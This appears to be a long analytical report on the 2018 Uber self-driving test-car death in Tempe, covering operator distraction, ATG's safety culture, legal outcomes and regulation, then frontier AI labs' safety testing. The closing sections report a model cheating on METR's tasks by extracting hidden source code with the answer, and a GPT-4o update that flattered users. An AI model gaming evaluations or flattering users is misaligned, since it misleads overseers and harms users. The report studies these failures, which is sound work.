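Vasquez knew about the ban on phones, and Arizona law also forbids drivers from watching video on a screen. She put the phone in place before leaving the garage, and the show streamed for the whole trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The Tempe police calculated that she could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg, and called the crash "entirely avoidable".

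Research on complacency explains why people's attention drifts, but starting a television show is a choice. Some of Vasquez's colleagues also made this distinction. Flavio Beltran, whom ATG had dismissed for taking a photo from a test car, told Smiley that her behaviour was "above and beyond not doing your job". Many of the nine operators Smiley interviewed took pride in their role of preventing crashes.

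In a 2021 court filing, her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the show. They said she was only listening to it, which ATG allowed, and that the phone by her right knee was her work phone, on which she was monitoring company messages in Slack, a workplace chat app. Her own phone was on the passenger seat, and the video shows her reaching there after the crash to call the emergency services.

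This contradicts her statement to the NTSB that her work phone was on the passenger seat, her own was in her purse, and she had been attending to the tablet. According to Nieman Storyboard, the NTSB's record of her interview includes nothing about her using Slack just before the crash. Several employees also told Smiley that operators working alone were supposed to read messages only on breaks or when parked. But the detail about the emergency call is specific, and it conflicts with the NTSB's inference about which phone she was looking at. She was not watching the road on either account, but if the lawyers were right, she was distracted by a task that the second operator used to do, and much more of the blame belongs to ATG.

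### The case that ATG should have expected it

Green argues that it hardly matters which phone Vasquez was looking at. He thinks the question is why she felt comfortable looking away at all, and answers that she had learned from 72 uneventful laps that nothing would happen. He calls the idea that anyone could watch the same route attentively for 73 laps "nonsense".

He also points out that the car gave no timely request to take over, which supervisors of some automated systems can rely on. That argument is weaker, because ATG trained its operators to catch errors without such a request and programmed the cars on the training track to make mistakes for them to correct.

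The evidence also doesn't show that "no one can do it", since nobody knows how many of ATG's operators behaved as Vasquez did. But a manager could have been nearly certain that some operator would stop watching, even without knowing which one. If each of the 254 operators in Tempe had only a 1% chance of becoming seriously and persistently distracted, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.99²⁵⁴, or about 92%. The 1% is invented, but ATG had already caught 18 operators using phones, even though it checked only occasionally. This is compatible with holding Vasquez responsible for failing to watch.

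Landsberg began his concurring statement with the same thought, writing that the crash was not an accident because everything about it was predictable "except for the exact time and place". He blamed the operator for breaking a rule she knew, the pedestrian for ignoring the signs, ATG's managers for relaxing because the car seemed to be doing well, and NHTSA for offering advice where it should have made rules. Green quotes a passage on the operator's repeated trips from this statement as if it were the view of the whole board.

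Landsberg still agreed with the board's ordering of the causes. Yet if the crash was predictable, the people who designed the testing were best placed to predict it. Green suggests comparing how much time and knowledge each party had. ATG had months, its own incident records and the published research on complacency. Vasquez had a few seconds to react, although she could have put her phone away at any point that evening.

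### How researchers reconstructed the crash

Academic studies have mostly concluded that the organisation mattered more than the operator, partly because of the theories they start from. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, holds that safety is a property of the whole system and that accidents come from unintended interactions among its parts. *System safety engineering* (2014) explains that she contrasts this view with traditional analysis, which looks for a single cause and most often finds operator error.

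In *Models and methods for collision analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues looked for a good method for investigating road collisions in Britain, which had no national body for the purpose. They applied eight methods to the Uber crash, compared them on systemic, theoretical, methodological and practical criteria, and recommended the AcciMap together with an Actor Map.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen devised the AcciMap, a chart with a row for each level of a system, typically from government and regulators at the top, through company management, to the people and equipment at the scene. The analyst places each decision or event in its row and draws lines to whatever it influenced. The Actor Map shows who was at each level. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon use these methods to move attention from the driver and pedestrian to the wider influences that were "necessary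 for the collision to occur".

The comparison is better evidence about the methods than about who was to blame. *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), a version of the study for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, states that the comparison relied on expert judgement. An AcciMap also has rows for management and government, so analysts using one will nearly always find causes there. A factor can be necessary for the crash without being important, as Uber's existence was. The method is good for finding places to intervene, but it can't show that a regulator's omission mattered more than an operator's.

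In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) built a theory from the case. He collected 48 public documents: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He labelled everything in them that seemed relevant to the crash, grouped the labels into broader concepts, and compared these with existing theories of accidents. This gave him 24 patterns of failure in five domains.

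| Domain | Source of risk | Example at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Parts of a system that depend on one another | New software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and management | No staff had the dedicated job of managing operational safety |
| Technological | The abilities and limits of the machine | The car relied on experimental software for all its collision avoidance |
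| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know about the system | ATG reportedly disbanded a team that tested cars in difficult situations |
| Cultural | Shared values, beliefs and habits | Managers presumed that people could watch automation for long periods |

Macrae's most useful idea is "learning lag", which occurs when a company operates a system faster than it can learn from it. He concludes that developers should limit operation to what they can analyse. This gives a general reason for Miller's proposal to cut the fleet. A company could check for learning lag by comparing, for example, its near misses per week with the investigations it completes per week.

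He also argues that an organisation's culture can affect its products, and that a company that overlooked signs of danger built a car that discounted them too. However, engineers could have chosen the same braking rule simply because they were worried about false alarms.

Macrae calls the framework provisional. He studied one crash and did not study a comparable company that had avoided one. Most of his evidence for the cultural domain comes from a few reporters with anonymous sources. He also does not weight the 24 patterns, so the framework cannot be used to rank the operator's failure against ATG's.

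### How standards slipped

Two older theories help explain how a company full of capable people could end up with so few safeguards. Rasmussen described work as taking place inside three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe operation. Managers push work away from economic failure, and employees looking for easier ways to do their jobs push it away from unacceptable workload. Both pressures move work towards the boundary of unsafe operation, which people may not see until they cross it.

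The theory fits both ATG's managers and its operators. Sending out one operator per car let the company run more cars with the same staff, although Uber told Smiley that cost was not a factor. Looking at a phone made a dull evening easier for an operator. Neither change had any visible bad result for months, and each made the other more dangerous. On this theory, the operator and her managers were responding to similar pressures, so the choice between them as the cause looks less stark.

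The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Because each flight returned safely, they began to accept damage that the original design did not allow. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually treat a departure from their own standard as normal because nothing has gone wrong.

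Her idea explains only some of the failures behind the Tempe death. It fits ATG's drug testing and its phone ban, for which the written penalty was dismissal but half of the 18 offenders got retraining instead. It does not fit the removal of the second operator, which managers announced as a new procedure. It also fits the software poorly, because ATG had few written safety standards for its engineers to deviate from. ATG had not yet built an elaborate safety system like the one NASA's staff learned to work around.

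### Is "safety culture" just a label?

A sceptic could say that "inadequate safety culture" explains nothing, because investigators infer a bad culture from the safeguards they find missing after a death, then give that culture as the reason the safeguards were missing. By this reasoning, almost any company would be found to have a bad safety culture after a fatal accident.

The NTSB's evidence gives some support for blaming the organisation. Some of it had no connection with the crash, including the skipped drug tests and the lack of a fatigue policy. Such neglect would be unexpected if ATG had merely been unlucky in the safeguards that mattered that night. Most of the evidence was also observable the day before the crash, when ATG already had no safety manager, no safety plan and hardly any video checks. The investigation could also have found evidence against the board's conclusion, such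 as a written risk assessment from before ATG removed the second operator, or a log of regular video reviews.

The number of weak safeguards also suggests a shared cause. If a company has five safeguards, each with a one-in-five chance of being weak for unrelated reasons, all five would be weak in only about one company in 3,000 (0.2⁵). This calculation overstates the evidence for a shared cause, because investigators study companies that have had a crash, where several safeguards are likely to have failed together. The shared cause could also be something other than culture, such as a few overstretched managers making every decision.

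The sceptic is right on one point. The NTSB's report shows that ATG's practices were inadequate, but not that they were unusually bad for the industry in 2018. The NTSB compared ATG with an ideal drawn largely from aviation and did not examine any other developer's safety culture.

Blaming "culture" can also make it harder to see who decided what. Particular managers chose to use one operator per car and to leave the video unwatched, but the board named none of them in its statement of cause. Some employees were surprised that no leader lost their job over the death, according to Nieman Storyboard. The concept of culture helps predict where else a company may be weak, but it is a poor substitute for finding out who removed a particular safeguard and why.

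### Settlements, charges and a plea

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and her daughter, Christine Wood, ten days after the crash. Wood put the amount in the low millions of dollars. Months later, Uber also settled with Herzberg's parents and son. Wood also sued Arizona for negligence, and the state's lawyers argued that Uber was liable for its employee's conduct. That case was dismissed. Because Uber settled, no civil court ruled on how it had run its tests.

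The police at first sounded sympathetic to both Uber and the operator, Vasquez. Within a day of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that it would have been hard to avoid and that Uber was probably not at fault. The police's tone changed after they received the streaming records. During the investigation, a technical program manager warned the lead detective in a 48-minute phone call that Vasquez might take too much of the blame and that Uber had ignored risks in its rush to get cars on the road. The call seems to have had little effect.

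In March 2019 the Yavapai County prosecutor, who had taken over the case from Maricopa County because of a conflict of interest, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. That was eight months before the NTSB published its findings on ATG's safety culture. Michael Piccarreta, a defence lawyer who reviewed the case for Wired, thought the company was "one step removed" from the death. In his view, prosecutors would have needed to show that Uber sent the cars out knowing this would happen and not caring. Uber could reply that it had put a person in the car to prevent crashes.

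A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez in August 2020 for negligent homicide with a dangerous instrument, which carried four to eight years in prison. To convict her, a jury would have had to find more than ordinary negligence: a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in her position. The defence argued that she should be compared with a reasonable operator of a self-driving test car, and that even the NTSB called such distraction typical. Under that standard, the research on complacency supports the defence. Her lawyers also asked for a new grand jury, because the first had heard nothing about Uber's decisions or automation complacency. A judge refused in February 2022.

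No jury decided these questions. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the conduct killed anyone, so her conviction does not establish how much of the death was due to her and how much to the company.

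### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez was in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from earlier disasters, including the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

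Uber's conduct after the crash fits the description well. Three days later, its representatives told police and federal investigators that the software had recognised Herzberg and done nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her had been Vasquez's job, according to a police report that Smiley obtained. This accurately described the design. ATG had made the operator responsible for every emergency the software could not handle, so any such failure could be blamed on the operator. Uber paid for Vasquez's first defence lawyer, who sat beside the company's own lawyer when the NTSB interviewed her. She later hired a team that Uber did not pay.

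Elish's concept fits less well in another respect, because it concerns operators who have little real control, and Vasquez could have stopped the car by braking. But she had no control over the conditions of the job, such as working alone and getting no alert when the software detected an emergency. She also didn't take all of the blame, since the NTSB's findings did lasting harm to Uber's reputation. Elish's concept describes who gets blamed, and that person may deserve some of the blame.

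The consequences were still much heavier for Vasquez than for Uber. Vasquez lost her job and spent nearly three years under indictment. Uber's first settlement was a few million dollars, probably less than 1% of ATG's annual spending. Jonathan Barentine, who had trained operators in Tempe, told Smiley he felt shame when he heard about the charge. "We owed Rafaela better oversight and support," he said.

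## What did Uber and the regulators change, and did the changes last?

ATG resumed testing on public roads on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash. It tested on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software, the operators' working conditions and its organisation, but the rules for other developers changed much less.

### Changes to the car

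Volvo's AEB and collision warning now stayed on while the ADS was driving. According to the NTSB, ATG moved its own radars to a different frequency so that they no longer interfered with Volvo's, and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority if both initiated an emergency stop. ATG also shortened the action-suppression period in stages, watching for side effects, and then removed it. After that, the ADS braked hard in every emergency, even when braking could only soften the impact.

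The most important change for a case like Herzberg's was to how the software predicted movement. It could now predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing the road, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. In ATG's simulation of the Tempe crash, the September 2018 version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

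With four seconds of warning, the car would not have needed an emergency stop. At 44 mph it covers about 79 metres in that time, and to stop within that distance it would have to decelerate at about 2.5 m/s², roughly a third of ATG's old limit. So if the simulation is right, better prediction would have saved Herzberg even under the old braking rules.

It is weak evidence about the software in general, though. ATG's engineers had had six months to study this crash, and a system that handles it may still fail in a different one. A harder test would have used crossings the engineers had never seen.

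The lower speed probably reduced the danger more than any of the new software. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph and about 29 metres from 45 mph. Even without braking, a car travelling at 25 mph would kill about one in ten of the pedestrians it hit, according to Tefft's estimates, the higher of the two sets used earlier. But this protection would last only as long as ATG kept its cars slow, and a taxi service would eventually have to go faster.

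### Changes to the operators' work

ATG put two people in each car again and called them "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat had the only job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency, while the other logged events and acted as a second monitor. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, and a break was compulsory after two. The old policy had allowed ten hours of driving. Operators who stayed on needed at least 30 more hours of training, and everyone had to requalify each year. ATG also gave investigators records showing that it now carried out its drug tests.

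A new camera system monitored the person in the driver's seat. If that person looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. On the night of the crash, such a system would almost certainly have reacted when Vasquez looked away for 26.5 seconds on the first lap. Her supervisor might then have called her before the car returned to the same stretch of road on its second lap. The system might have missed many of her later glances, because 16 of the 23 in the last three minutes lasted less than three seconds.

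The cameras also gave each operator individual feedback. In Cymek's experiments, such feedback made two monitors better than one. ATG told the NTSB that it used the system for coaching.

### Changes to the organisation

ATG set up a safety department under a new employee with long experience in safety management, and moved the training and operational safety teams into it from operations. The head of operations was then no longer responsible for judging whether operations were safe. An outside review that ATG commissioned recommended much of this reorganisation, along with unannounced checks on operators.

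Employees who spoke to Business Insider in the autumn of 2018 doubted that the culture had changed. They had some grounds for doubt, since senior managers were still talking about a public demonstration in 2019. Eric Meyhofer also still led the division in December 2019, when the NTSB (2019) addressed its recommendation to him. The crash may have made him more careful, and ATG made its reforms under him. But employees who had thought him impatient with objections before the crash had little reason to expect him to be more receptive afterwards.

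The NTSB was also cautious. It thought the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but concluded only that the combination of new oversight and a planned safety management system (SMS) "begins to address" the failures it had found. In August 2020 Uber promised to publish more about the safety of its cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). It agreed to sell the division four months later.

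### The sale to Aurora

Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, completed its purchase of Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, in January 2021. By then, ATG had tested on public roads under its new arrangements for at most about two years. It had told the NTSB in May 2019 that its safety management system would take four to five years to complete.

The NTSB nevertheless closed its SMS recommendation within months of the sale, rating the response "Exceeds Recommended Action". Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, said in an interview with Aurora (2021) that only five other highway recommendations had earned that rating since 2010. He credited ATG with setting up an SMS and promoting the idea to the rest of the industry. The NTSB's web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the closing date as 26 April 2024, but Sumwalt was already discussing the closure in June 2021,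 so the 2024 date must be a later entry or a mistake.

The rating is a real compliment from a board that had criticized ATG harshly, although Sumwalt was speaking as a guest of the company that now owned the division. It shows that the NTSB was satisfied with ATG's response, but not how well the SMS would have worked under a deadline, with hundreds of operators and cars driving at 45 mph. Uber sold ATG before the reforms were tested under those conditions, so nobody can say whether they would have lasted.

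Aurora later concentrated on trucks. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, recounts that Aurora asked federal regulators to exempt it from warning-light rules that hindered driverless trucks. The regulators refused, and Aurora sued but dropped the suit in October 2025. In January 2026 the regulators gave it a temporary waiver, and Aurora has asked for five years. The request doesn't show that Aurora's safety work has weakened, since the rules assume a driver on board. But it raises the question of whether a company that sets aside an existing safeguard has replaced it with something equally good, a question ATG handled badly with Volvo's brakes.

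### The rules before the crash

NHTSA sets federal safety standards for vehicles, and the states regulate how people drive them. This division does not work well for a self-driving test car supervised by an employee. In 2018, NHTSA had no standard for automated driving systems and did not require automatic emergency braking on new cars, so ATG broke no federal standard when it switched off Volvo's system.

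NHTSA's 2017 guidance listed 12 areas of safety and invited developers to describe their approach in a voluntary self-assessment, which the agency did not grade. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had a permit to test in California. FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash* reports that Jennifer Homendy, then a member of the NTSB, said there is "a big difference" between "should" and "shall" in a law.

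Arizona had updated its rules seventeen days before the crash. The governor's new order required companies that tested with nobody in the car to send the state a written statement that their vehicles met certain basic conditions, but the transport department had no process for checking it. Companies with an operator in the car did not have to send a statement. The state was treating a person behind the wheel as a sufficient safeguard, just after ATG had made that person's job harder.

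Arizona's governor suspended ATG's testing in the state eight days after Herzberg's death. When the NTSB issued its report in November 2019, other companies could still test there under the same conditions ATG had.

### Six recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations, H-19-47 to H-19-52. The table gives their status according to the NTSB (2023), the board's web page, Sumwalt's interview and NHTSA's list of open recommendations.

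| Number | Addressed to | What the NTSB asked for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Make developers submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads | Open; response rated unacceptable |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments, including how companies monitor their operators | Open; response rated unacceptable |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open; still awaiting a response in March 2023 |
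| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | Open; still awaiting a response in March 2023 |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt such rules | Closed in December 2020; acceptable action |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Complete its SMS | Closed by June 2021; exceeded the recommendation |

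Only the recommendations that would have made a government impose a duty on developers remain open. The association of state vehicle officials could satisfy the board by passing information and encouragement to the states, even if no state acted on them.

In a March 2020 letter explaining its refusal, NHTSA (2020) wrote that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate the information in a self-assessment, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to promote transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement and asked the NTSB to rate this an acceptable response, but the NTSB did not.

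NHTSA's argument is stronger against H-19-48, which asks it to evaluate companies' safety plans, than against H-19-47, which asks it to make companies submit them, because only evaluation requires some idea of what a good plan contains. NHTSA could reply that a compulsory plan soon becomes a formality if nobody can evaluate it. The NTSB accepted that the software's ability to perceive the road is hard to measure, but ATG's worst gaps in Tempe were much easier to spot. For example, an official could have asked who reviewed the operators' videos and how often, and ATG would have had no good answer.

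Pennsylvania's experience also suggests that a regulator can do this kind of review. After the crash, the state drew up guidance under which it asked developers how they trained operators and dealt with fatigue and inattention. For testing above 25 mph, it wanted either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. Six companies applied under the voluntary scheme, and the state asked each for more documents or explanations before granting a permit. By November 2019, all six were using two operators. The NTSB warned that nobody had measured whether such state rules reduce crashes, so Pennsylvania's example doesn't show how much a review improves safety.

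### The rules in late 2026

As of December 2026, no federal rule requires a developer to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads. In June, NHTSA withdrew a proposal from the end of the Biden administration for AV STEP, a voluntary national programme. According to Covington, the agency noted that few companies seemed likely to join and that safety advocates thought a voluntary programme too weak. The NTSB had found much the same weaknesses in the voluntary self-assessments.

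The main federal duty is to report crashes. A standing order requires dozens of companies to send NHTSA incident reports, and the agency acts on them. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, whose automated cars had crashed in Texas while changing lanes or responding to vehicles and obstacles ahead. This is more oversight than ATG faced in 2018, but because it starts with a crash, NHTSA would not have learned through it about unwatched videos or a missing second operator.

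Most of the new federal work aims to allow cars without a steering wheel or pedals. *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that NHTSA has proposed changes to six safety standards for this purpose and expects to issue final rules soon. Such standards would have helped little in Tempe, where the car could stop well enough but its software never applied the brakes. The proposal on brakes, for example, keeps the existing requirements for stopping distance but does not address whether the software applies the brakes when it should.

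Companies can also apply for an exemption from the safety standards. In July 2026 Amazon-owned Zoox received the first one that lets a developer run driverless cars commercially, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Before granting this kind of exemption, NHTSA generally has to find that the car is at least as safe as one that meets the standards. This advance review covers only vehicles that don't meet a standard. An ordinary car with added sensors usually needs no exemption, so a company could still set up a programme like ATG's without one.

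NHTSA has begun work on a standard for how well automated systems drive. IT之家 describes trials in which NHTSA and several developers stage scenes at junctions with movable vehicles and dummy pedestrians. Such a test could catch software that doesn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It would do less about the NTSB's concern, which was the danger while the software is unfinished and the company is relying on other safeguards.

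Arizona has since passed a law that covers notifying the state, certifying vehicles and enforcement. BTW Media finds that the system still depends largely on companies' own attestations rather than on independent safety approval. If that is right, Arizona, which once required almost nothing of companies, now requires their assurances but still lacks the application and expert review that the NTSB wanted.

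### Which failures recurred elsewhere?

Inattention by the person supervising the automation is the problem that has most clearly recurred, though mostly in consumer cars. In 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system, hit stationary vehicles in fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The San Antonio driver was searching for a charging station and only glanced at the road, according to the Daily Herald, while the Philadelphia driver seemed to be looking at a phone held on top of the steering wheel.

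Homendy, by then the board's chair, repeated the lesson of Tempe almost word for word when she said people are "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks" (Shepardson, 2026). The NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up many short glances and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. Adding up glances would have detected Vasquez's inattention in the last three minutes better than a chime that waits several seconds. Eight years after Tempe, the board still had to ask a carmaker, Ford, to make sure that automatic emergency braking is on whenever its BlueCruise system is driving. The parallel is imperfect, because the BlueCruise drivers were customers with no employer to supervise them, and the board also named drink-driving as a problem.

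Tesla has long put the responsibility on the driver. Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, told the Senate that the NTSB had asked six manufacturers to limit their driver assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five described steps they were taking, but Tesla answered that such limits did not apply because the driver decides where the system is safe to use.

When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car, with no pedals or steering wheel. That employee could not take over by touching the brake, as the operator in Tempe could, and watching the monitors more closely would not solve this problem. A closer precedent than Tempe is the 2017 crash of an automated shuttle in Las Vegas, where the attendant was attentive but, in the NTSB's view, had too little means of taking control.

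Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had self-certified the car without asking for an exemption. Tesla's extended deadline to respond passed on 30 October with no public outcome, and in November the company brought the service to Dallas.

Other developers have removed the human monitor by making the car fully driverless. That eliminates complacency behind the wheel, but safety then depends on the software and on how the company responds when the software fails. At Cruise, both the software and the company's response failed in October 2023. A Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped, but the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

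Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what happened next. In a report that Cruise published in January 2024, the firm found that staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the following day. They played a video of the crash and relied on officials to notice the dragging without mentioning it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive anyone. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and a month later General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

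Uber does not seem to have repeated its secrecy of 2016, when it refused to get a California permit. After the Tempe crash, it gave the NTSB the data and video that made its failures public. So Cruise's concealment was a different failure from ATG's, and arguably a worse one for the industry, because regulators who depend on companies' reports cannot correct unreported problems.

Waymo is the best evidence that some developers do better. It found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is much stronger evidence than ATG's 560,000 miles on the Tempe loop, which could show almost nothing about safety, because Waymo has driven nearly 500 times as far and injuries are far more common than deaths. But an average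 reveals little about how the cars handle rare situations. In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. By the end of that month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, although Waymo said nobody had been hurt. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. Uber's ATG had kept its fleet running after one of its cars drove onto a sidewalk, and stopped only after someone died. California had also suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. In both cases, the state had a permit system it could use. Arizona's governor could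 also halt ATG's testing, but the state had never asked the company for an application, and it learned how ATG ran its cars from the investigation of the death.

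## Is safety work at frontier AI developers being weakened in similar ways?

Safety work at frontier AI developers is being weakened in some similar ways, though the evidence is uneven. Two cases come from the companies' own statements. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave up a pledge to pause training. In 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, admitted that it had launched an update although some of its testers had misgivings. Reports that companies rush testing or push out people who object depend much more on accounts from current and former employees. A federal agency examined ATG's records, but the public knows about frontier AI developers mainly from what they publish and what insiders tell reporters.

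### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, and that the testing had also become less thorough. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. An OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. This only partly addressed the report, because a policy can require a test without ensuring that testers have enough time to run it.

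Published dates support part of the report. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long outside testers had access to new models before release. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The table shows a selection of these entries and a later figure from METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models.

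| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruitment began about seven months before |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Invited experts | About two and a half months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
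| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

The first two rows exaggerate the drop. OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 seven months before launch but did not state how long each expert had access to the model, whereas METR had access to o1-preview for six days. Since late 2024 the figures have gone up and down without a clear trend. Companies that gave testers very little time may also have published no figure. So the data are consistent with a sharp fall before the Financial Times report, but they don't show that testing periods have kept shrinking.

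Outside testers get less time than European guidance recommends. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. GPT-5 came closest to this, with three weeks of testing and access four weeks before release. Anthropic described the testing arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

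Apollo Research, another outside tester, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo. Outside testing that can't be finished before launch offers little protection, as was true of ATG's cabin cameras, whose footage managers rarely reviewed.

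A simple calculation shows how much testing time can matter. Suppose a model has a fault that testers would need 20 working days to find on average, a figure invented for illustration, and suppose they are equally likely to find it on any day. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/20), or 14% for three days, 39% for ten, 63% for twenty and over 99% for six months. A company can make up for some lost time by using more testers or by reusing tests from an earlier, similar model, but extra testers help less when someone first has to design the experiment.

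The kind of access matters as well. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model and let it read the raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before its answer. METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. More automated tests would not have solved that problem, because somebody had to examine what the model had done.

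METR did not fully control what it published about OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information. Anthropic could review and edit the summary on Claude Opus 5.5 before METR signed off on the final text. Uber had less influence over the NTSB's final report.

None of these figures cover the time the companies' own staff spend on testing, which was a large part of what the Financial Times reported on. To check the newspaper's account, outsiders would need OpenAI's internal schedules for several launches and a record of which tests its staff dropped or cut short.

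### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an updated version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The updated model flattered people and was more likely to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Eight days later, the company published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and experts talked to the model in what staff called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

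The automated tests looked good, and the users in the trial liked the update. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of those impressions alone, and it decided to release the update.

The fault came from training, in which OpenAI partly rewards a model for answers that score well on a mixture of signals. It had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, the honest answer scores higher overall only when 0.8 + 0.5*w* is greater than 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so *w* must be below 0.5. If *w* starts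 at 0, three changes that each raise it by 0.2 would look harmless when engineers test them separately, but together they would make the flattering answer score higher. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI judged these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had started to train on, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. ATG's measure of "bad experiences" had a similar weakness, because braking hard for a real hazard counted against the car.

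This case is a weaker example of an overruled warning than those at ATG. Miller and the operators told their managers what was wrong and how to fix it. OpenAI's testers did not explicitly flag flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A company that held back every update because something felt off would release very little. But OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and the company had researchers working on emotional reliance. It had not yet turned any of this into a test that a new version had to pass before launch.

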